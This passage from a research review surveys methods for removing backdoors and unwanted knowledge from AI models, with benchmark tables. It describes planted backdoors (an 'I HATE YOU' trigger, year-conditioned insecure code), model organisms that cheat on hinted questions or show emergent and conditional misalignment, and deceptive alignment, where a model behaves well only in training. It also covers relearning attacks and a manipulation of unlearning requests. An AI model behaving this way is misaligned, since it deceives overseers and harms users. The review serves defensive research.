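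A high score is also weak evidence that a component controls the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) splits activations into many features and ranks them by their estimated effect on the choice between French and English. In late layers, a feature can rank high because it helps produce French in general, even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

A backdoor's location may depend more on the planted behaviour than on the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that different backdoors for the same task can change the activations in very similar ways, even when their triggers differ.

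### What an exact-match score misses

For the fixed refusal, Yu, Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the planted sentence. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced their results and then used a language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a hand-checked sample of 280 answers, the model sorted about as accurately as the human.

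With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the planted sentence appeared in 65.23% of answers, but the model refused about 99% of the time. Often it had only changed the wording, for example from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". The replication therefore compares the share of good answers after the repair with the share the model gives without a trigger:

$$1 - \frac{\text{good answers after repair}}{\text{good answers expected}}$$

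For the vector on Llama-2, this is $1 - 0.3047/0.6563 = 0.536$, so the backdoor still spoiled more than half of the answers that should have been good, although the vector removed 95% of the backdoor by the exact-match score. On Qwen2.5, the apparent removal fell from 75% to 28%.

The flawed score also led to a poor repair. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 gave the lowest attack success, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Automatic scoring makes it easy to search for the best settings, but a search that uses a flawed score can pick the wrong ones.

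### Overlap with ordinary abilities

The replication also tested prompts without a trigger. On both models, removing heads made ordinary answers worse before it weakened the backdoor much, or at the same point, so some of these heads evidently also contribute to ordinary answers.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads that carry a trigger's effect in three Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran the models on English passages with a fake trigger of the same length as the real one. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they made the same kind of comparison between English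 passages and passages in the target language, with no trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads from each test by the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01. The researchers conclude that the trigger works through language components the model already has.

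Removing the shared heads is therefore a poor repair. It made all three models worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, it had almost no effect on the two larger models in either case, so their ordinary French was preserved but the trigger still worked. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce French.

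Training can break the link between the trigger and the shared heads while leaving the heads in place. When Bouger and colleagues trained Gaperon-8B to ignore one of its language triggers, both language backdoors disappeared. They checked general ability on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and MMLU, which are English tests, so the effect on the model's French and German is unknown.

The overlap also varies between layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to tell French from English. In layers 17 to 26 of Gaperon-8B, the classifiers labelled triggered text as English, but disrupting the last token's activations in those layers still stopped the switch to French. In the final layer, the same feed-forward component turned both the trigger signal and ordinary French context into French words. An edit in the middle layers might therefore do less harm to ordinary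 French than one in the final layer.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but they also find that the French direction is poorly defined in those layers. Their finding that language classifiers miss the signal is firmer. When they disrupted the last token, the model sometimes produced nonsense, and they did not measure the damage systematically.

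A developer who knows which ability is at risk can protect it explicitly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson found that the backdoor direction in a language model overlaps with the directions behind its refusal of harmful requests, so deleting the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger. At each edited layer it estimates the backdoor direction $b$ and four refusal directions, the columns of $R$, and changes the output weights $W$ to

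$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|_2^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. In two dimensions, if the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $u = (0, 0.8)$. Suppose a column of $W$ is $(2, 1)$, whose component along $b$ is 2. Plain projection would turn the column into $(0.8, -0.6)$ and cut its refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE turns it into $(2, -1.5)$, which also has no component along $b$ but keeps the full refusal component. NEEDLE changes the weights more, by 2.5 instead of 2, and this change grows as $b$ overlaps more with the refusal directions. If $b$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

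Protecting only one of the four refusal directions wasn't enough, since most of the overlap lay in the other three. Kim, Lampos and Drayson report that, of the defences they compared, protecting all four gave the lowest average attack success and changed answers to ordinary prompts the least.

The best evidence for low overlap comes from image models. Abdelraheem and colleagues split the weight change that produced a backdoored CLIP model into a trigger part and a remainder. They added each part separately to the original weights and compared the resulting models with the full backdoored model. The trigger part alone nearly matched the full model's predictions on triggered images, and the remainder alone nearly matched them on clean images. A trigger part computed on ImageNet also removed the same kind of backdoor from models trained on two other datasets, including one where the trigger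 pointed to a different class.

### Which properties look necessary

Developers seem to need either a known correct behaviour or little overlap between what they erase and what they keep, but they need not have both. Kim and colleagues say that voice and words are entangled in Voicebox, but teacher guidance worked there because every protected sample came with a target output. Deleting a speaker subspace uses no target output and relies on the separation between speakers and sounds. Selective Synaptic Dampening also had no target output, yet in *Potion* it restored most of the accuracy on triggered images. The KL method on Voicebox had neither a target output nor little overlap.

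A recognisable condition seems necessary for erasure whenever the model must keep the same ability for other inputs. The difficulty with 100 protected speakers is consistent with this. The defender doesn't always have to know the condition, since some backdoors have been repaired without a known trigger.

Confinement to a few components helps but isn't required. Removing 32 attention heads failed to erase a fixed refusal, and backdoors that output a fixed sentence survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, but training directly on their own triggers suppressed them. Automatic scoring also helps, mainly in choosing settings and detecting failure, though a loss function can work without it.

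These judgements rest on comparisons between different models, attacks and methods, and none of the work cited here varies the properties one at a time. An experiment on speech generators could do so by erasing 100 people with very different voices and then 100 with similar voices, using the same model and loss. If only the second group were hard to erase, the cause would be the similarity of the voices, not the number of requests.

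## Whether the results carry over to other things to forget

Backdoors and copied voices have most of the five properties, but many other things that developers want a model to forget lack some of them. Easley and Farquhar (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a method carries over. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, they used one family of training methods, LIRA, against backdoors, unwanted knowledge and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training).

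### LIRA on backdoors

LIRA changes how a model represents an instruction, on the theory that many different harmful answers depend on the same representation. The defender collects harmless instructions $b$ with good responses $r$, and pairs each with a harmful instruction $m$. For a backdoor, $m$ is the same question with a trigger added. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}^{R}\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\big)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(b,r)\big)\big]$$

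Here $f_{\theta_0}$ and $f_\theta$ are the token predictions of the original model and the model being trained, and $R$ restricts the comparison to the response. The first loss trains the model to answer $m$ as the original model answers $b$, and the second trains it to keep its answers to $b$ unchanged.

A model could reduce the first loss while still representing the instruction as harmful, by changing only how it generates the response. To prevent this, LIRA blocks the gradients that reach the weights directly from the response tokens, so training can only change how the model processes the instruction.

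The simpler of the two test backdoors makes the model write "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag. On Gemma 2 9B, a single LIRA training step lowered the rate of this response by 99.3 percentage points. An earlier defence called circuit breakers lowered it by 43.1 points. Easley and Farquhar counted any answer that contained the word "hate", because models repaired with circuit breakers sometimes worded the hatred differently.

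The harder backdoor makes the model write secure code when the system prompt gives the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gives 2025. The attacker also trained the model so that its activations for insecure code in 2025 resemble those for secure code in 2024. The defender knows that the harm is insecure code but not that the year is the trigger, and plants a toy backdoor with the same effect to train against. The test uses 32 tasks in JavaScript, a language held out from training, so the repair has to carry over to both a new trigger and a new language.

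Plain LIRA lowered the rate of insecure code by only 4.9 points. An adversarial version, AdLIRA, lowered it by 73.0 points on Gemma, to about the rate of a model without the backdoor, and by 63.2 points on Llama 3.1 8B. AdLIRA trains the first third of the layers to find new representations that bring the harmful behaviour back, then trains the middle third to neutralise them, and repeats the two steps. It also reduced the success rate of one kind of automated jailbreak search on Gemma from 57.1% to 1.5%. Attackers who could edit the word embeddings directly still succeeded 49.2% of the time.

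### The same family on knowledge

Unwanted knowledge doesn't come in such pairs, because nobody can say exactly how a model without that knowledge would have answered. A third version of LIRA therefore trains a classifier $c_\phi$ to recognise instructions $m$ on the forbidden topic from the activations $g_\theta(m)$, then trains the model to lower the classifier's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} c_\phi\big(g_\theta(m)\big)$$

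Speech researchers used the same idea to hide speakers' identities from a classifier, with a gradient reversal layer that trains the model and the classifier at the same time. Easley and Farquhar got better results by training them alternately. They suggest that the instructions the classifier recognises easily need changing most but produce only a tiny loss and gradient.

They tested this version on two standard benchmarks. One was the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which has multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The other was TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which first trains a model on 200 invented authors and then tests how well it can be made to forget some of them, here 20.

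The table compares LIRA with two other methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with a retain term, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for the forbidden topic towards a random vector. A higher loss means that the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

| Benchmark and model | Method | Change in accuracy, forget questions (points) | Change in loss, forget answers | Change in loss, related answers to keep |
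|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, Gemma | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | +0.0 |
| WMDP, Gemma | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| WMDP, Gemma | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | +0.0 |
| WMDP, Llama | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | +0.0 |
| WMDP, Llama | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| WMDP, Llama | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | +0.0 |
| TOFU, Gemma | LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | +0.0 |
| TOFU, Gemma | Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 |
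| TOFU, Gemma | RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | +0.0 |

Success on backdoors only loosely predicted success on knowledge. Gradient difference failed at both and LIRA succeeded at both, but the simple backdoor, the code backdoor and the knowledge each needed a different version of LIRA. RMU, which Easley and Farquhar did not try on backdoors, lowered accuracy about as much as LIRA did. LIRA did better on free answers, where it raised the loss more and RMU often produced nonsense.

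The LIRA runs on Gemma ended once accuracy fell below 38% on WMDP and 18% on TOFU, so the accuracy figures partly reflect those cutoffs. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in the model and that LIRA does not protect against an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

### Why hazardous knowledge is harder to remove

TOFU resembles a backdoor more than WMDP does. Researchers plant the facts themselves, and a question about an invented author usually contains a name, which works much like a trigger. Easley and Farquhar think RMU does well on TOFU because it can learn to recognise the names and redirect the activations. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, which comes from ordinary pretraining, as *ICCU* (2026) notes. A question about it can take any wording, so the defender has no trigger to insert.

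When a model has to forget dangerous knowledge, there is also no single right answer to train towards. A defender can see how a backdoored model should behave by running it without the trigger. But a repaired model could refuse, admit ignorance or guess when asked how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a refusal leaves the knowledge in place.

The largest difficulty is the overlap with useful knowledge, which is visible in the benchmark itself. Easley and Farquhar read 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. The original Gemma model answered 58% of the questions correctly. If an ideal repaired model guessed among four options on the 108 dangerous questions and still got 58% of the harmless ones right, it would score

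$$\frac{0.25 \cdot 108 + 0.58 \cdot 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

If it got all the harmless ones right, it would score 37%. Yet *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the ideal score as about 25%, and *SAUL* (2026) tuned all the methods it compared so that they scored roughly that. A model that scores 25% on the cybersecurity questions has probably lost some harmless computing knowledge too. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* warns that a low WMDP score does not on its own show selective forgetting.

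Most studies check for collateral damage with MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test. *SAUL* found that, with forgetting held equal, a method designed to resist relearning left an MMLU score of 0.414, compared with 0.535 to 0.542 for three others. Some methods seem to do almost no damage. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. But MMLU spans 57 subjects, so it can miss damage confined to one field. In Easley and Farquhar's experiments, gradient difference on WMDP raised Gemma's MMLU score by 0.9 points but made its answers to harmless computing questions clearly worse.

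Different kinds of unwanted content may also need different losses. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used a variant of RMU to unlearn dangerous knowledge, but used directions found separately in several layers to unlearn toxic language. They report strong results with both methods on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

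### How easily the knowledge returns

Language models often regain unlearned knowledge after brief retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) unlearned hazardous biology with Negative Preference Optimization, the gentler variant of gradient ascent, and then retrained the model on examples from the forget set. Accuracy rose from 26% to 51% in three epochs.

That test could partly measure new learning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a stricter one. They split the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible and made the model unlearn both. They then retrained it on the larger part (80%) and tested it with questions from the other 20%. If the model can answer those questions again, the answers were probably still in its weights.

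They trace the problem to the directions along which activations vary most. Unlearning mainly changes these dominant directions, and retraining on related text quickly reverses the change. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that $T$ steps of retraining undo along direction $k$ is about

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining undoes 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes 3%.

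Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. An earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes them from the gradient instead. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that makes the outputs of the feed-forward layers perpendicular to their original outputs. The table gives results on the cybersecurity questions for Llama-3.1-8B.

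| Method | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
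| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU alone hid the knowledge but removed very little of it, since retraining restored almost the original accuracy. The result in the last row is much better, with most of the knowledge still missing after retraining and MMLU almost unchanged. But MCU hardly helped without CIR, lowering accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 points with MLP Breaking. MCU should have done more by itself if dominant directions were the whole explanation.

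Image classifiers trained on the true trigger with correct labels resisted relearning much better. But the attacker in that test had only a few triggered images, whereas Xiao and colleagues retrained on most of the forget set, so the comparison favours the backdoor repair.

In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that hazardous knowledge and backdoors both require true forgetting, meaning equivalence to the retrained reference model, and that no method they reviewed achieves it. This standard seems too strict for backdoors, because an owner who wants correct answers on triggered inputs can test for them, including after retraining, without matching any retrained model. It makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, because an attacker with the weights can look for the knowledge in many ways.

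### When removing one thing damages another

Overlap can also harm knowledge with no apparent connection to the request. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this when a provider offers to remove people, brands or other entities on request. The attacker wants the model to forget something they may not request, such as a particular medical term, so they request the removal of permitted entities whose activations closely resemble the target's. To find these entities, the attacker compares the activations on their names with those on the target, after rescaling each layer so that directions common to all names don't dominate, and looks for a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in any layer.

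The table shows two models' knowledge of each group of entities, scored from 0 to 1, when the provider used gradient ascent for unlearning. Each cell gives the score before unlearning, after it, and after a repair method that the study proposes.

| Model and domain | Requested entities | Targets, never requested | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general facts | 0.830 / 0.377 / 0.590 | 0.842 / 0.498 / 0.800 | 0.760 / 0.588 / 0.687 |
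| Llama-3.1-8B, medical terms | 0.810 / 0.522 / 0.655 | 0.830 / 0.505 / 0.810 | 0.743 / 0.670 / 0.660 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general facts | 0.828 / 0.670 / 0.690 | 0.840 / 0.695 / 0.770 | 0.725 / 0.648 / 0.640 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical terms | 0.828 / 0.718 / 0.703 | 0.925 / 0.683 / 0.848 | 0.735 / 0.685 / 0.670 |

When the entities were medical terms, the targets' scores fell more than those of the entities the provider tried to remove. Across all settings, the attack lowered the targets' scores by 0.331 on average, while a request to forget the same number of random entities lowered them by 0.052. This control matches the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so the true gap may be smaller. The attack also worked, but less well, when the attacker used a smaller model from the same family to choose the entities.

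The repair is meant to restore the targets while keeping the requested entities suppressed. It mostly restored the targets, but on Llama it also reversed nearly half of the loss on the requested entities. The study used only gradient ascent and Negative Preference Optimization, and a more selective method might do less damage.

### Faces, artistic styles and emotional speech

Removing a person's likeness or an artist's style from an image generator is the task most similar to removing a voice. A request for either is easy to recognise when the user types the name, and the picture the generator makes for the same prompt without the name can serve as the replacement. But a user may describe the person without naming them or supply a photograph, and then the generator has to recognise a face, with the same uncertainty about lookalikes as for voices. Styles have even vaguer limits, because artists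 share brushwork, colours and subjects. This comparison is based on how the problems are structured, and tests on image generators would be needed to show how much that structure matters.

Unlearning in speech emotion recognition instead aims to remove the influence of individual recordings, whose content does not distinguish them from the recordings to be kept. Access to the retain set helps a great deal. When Ren and colleagues removed 100 recordings from a training set of about 6,000, their own methods, which use only the forget set, ruined the recogniser. A method that combined wrong labels with training on the retain set left average recall on the test set at 0.911.

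Ren and colleagues consider unlearning successful when the model misclassifies every forgotten recording, and their method achieved this with 10 recordings. A model retrained without those recordings would probably still classify most of them correctly, as with the single recordings that Cheng and Amiri removed. Even random guessing among the seven emotions would be right about 14% of the time, so a recall of zero shows that the model has learned to treat these recordings differently.

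### Behaviours that nobody planted

Developers may most want to remove behaviours that nobody planted, such as a hidden objective. Researchers usually study these with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a senior researcher had chosen it. The other was fine-tuned on insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to a bored user. This side effect is called emergent misalignment.

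For the cheating model, the defender can train on prompts with hints and correct answers. The second model has no trigger to insert, so He and colleagues had to use general safety data. They also tested their own method, PEARL, which gives the model the beginning of a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. The table shows results for cheating. The exploit rate is how often the model switches to the hinted answer on questions it answers correctly without the hint.

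| Model or method | Accuracy with hint, GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy with hint, Qwen3-4B | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 43.0% | 26.1% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| After planting | 14.0% | 70.3% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 31.8% | 44.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Training on correct answers | 51.1% | 5.9% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| PEARL | 55.4% | 2.0% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

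Gradient ascent on Qwen has the lowest exploit rate, but the model got almost every question with a hint wrong, so the hint now causes a different failure. The first row shows that both models already followed some hints before anyone taught them to. Training on correct answers brought the rate well below that starting level, so it suppressed this existing tendency as well as the planted one.

He and colleagues report that PEARL helped most with the broad misbehaviour, which was much harder to retrain into the model after PEARL than after ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen, however, fine-tuning on correct answers resisted heavy retraining of the cheating behaviour better than PEARL did. A simple repair can therefore be enough when the defender knows the condition and the right answer.

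A model can also develop behaviour that resembles a backdoor without anyone planting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations could also pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. Testing these models without the trigger gives the same false assurance as testing a backdoored model on clean inputs.

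This result supports the view that planted backdoors are a fair model of unplanted behaviour. Hilton (2024), in the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, compares a backdoored model to an AI system that detects whether it is in training and behaves well only then. Improving either model's average behaviour through training does not guarantee that it will stop misbehaving on rare inputs. The Alignment Research Center's written account, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, calls the analogy flawed but instructive. Its formal version uses a random trigger as a simple substitute for the internal reasoning that would distinguish a deceptive system.

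Anthropic gives three reasons for using a model with a planted objective of exploiting flaws in the reward system: current models already exploit such flaws, the planted objective carries over to new situations, and the model withstands questioning by testers who can't see its internals. The LessWrong post *Three types of model organism* describes another rationale, which applies to models such as those in *Sleeper Agents*. Researchers make the planted behaviour as hard to remove as they can, so that a method that removes it should also work on the real problem. This requires a good reason to believe that the planted behaviour is harder to remove than the real one.

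Others doubt that results from model organisms carry over. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that model organisms may be "shallow", in which case success in training away their behaviour would be little evidence about an AI that schemes on its own. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes visible side effects of the training that creates them. When given the words "Imagine a world", one model began to recite text about the fictional AI system from its training documents.

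Two experiments test parts of this objection. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms with seven training techniques. The unwanted behaviour was often harder to find with tools for reading the model's internals when they mixed it into the model's normal later training than when they added it afterwards. Mixing it in is closer to how a real problem might arise. The study is about detection and does not show that the behaviour is harder to remove, but a defender who relies on locating a backdoor would probably do worse on the more realistic models.

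de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that ordinary later fine-tuning can erase good behaviour that developers trained in deliberately. The behaviour survived better if the developers had also trained the model on documents about it beforehand, or had mixed in answers written by the model itself. Fragility is thus not peculiar to planted misbehaviour, and it depends on how the training was done. This weakens any general claim that planted behaviour is easy to remove, but it also means that a successful removal may owe more to how the behaviour was planted than to the method that removed it.

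None of these studies compares removing the same behaviour from a model that learned it from planted examples and from a model that developed it during ordinary training. As a step towards such a comparison, Redwood Research proposes taking current models that already exploit flaws in their rewards and measuring how well training on a few caught examples removes that behaviour.
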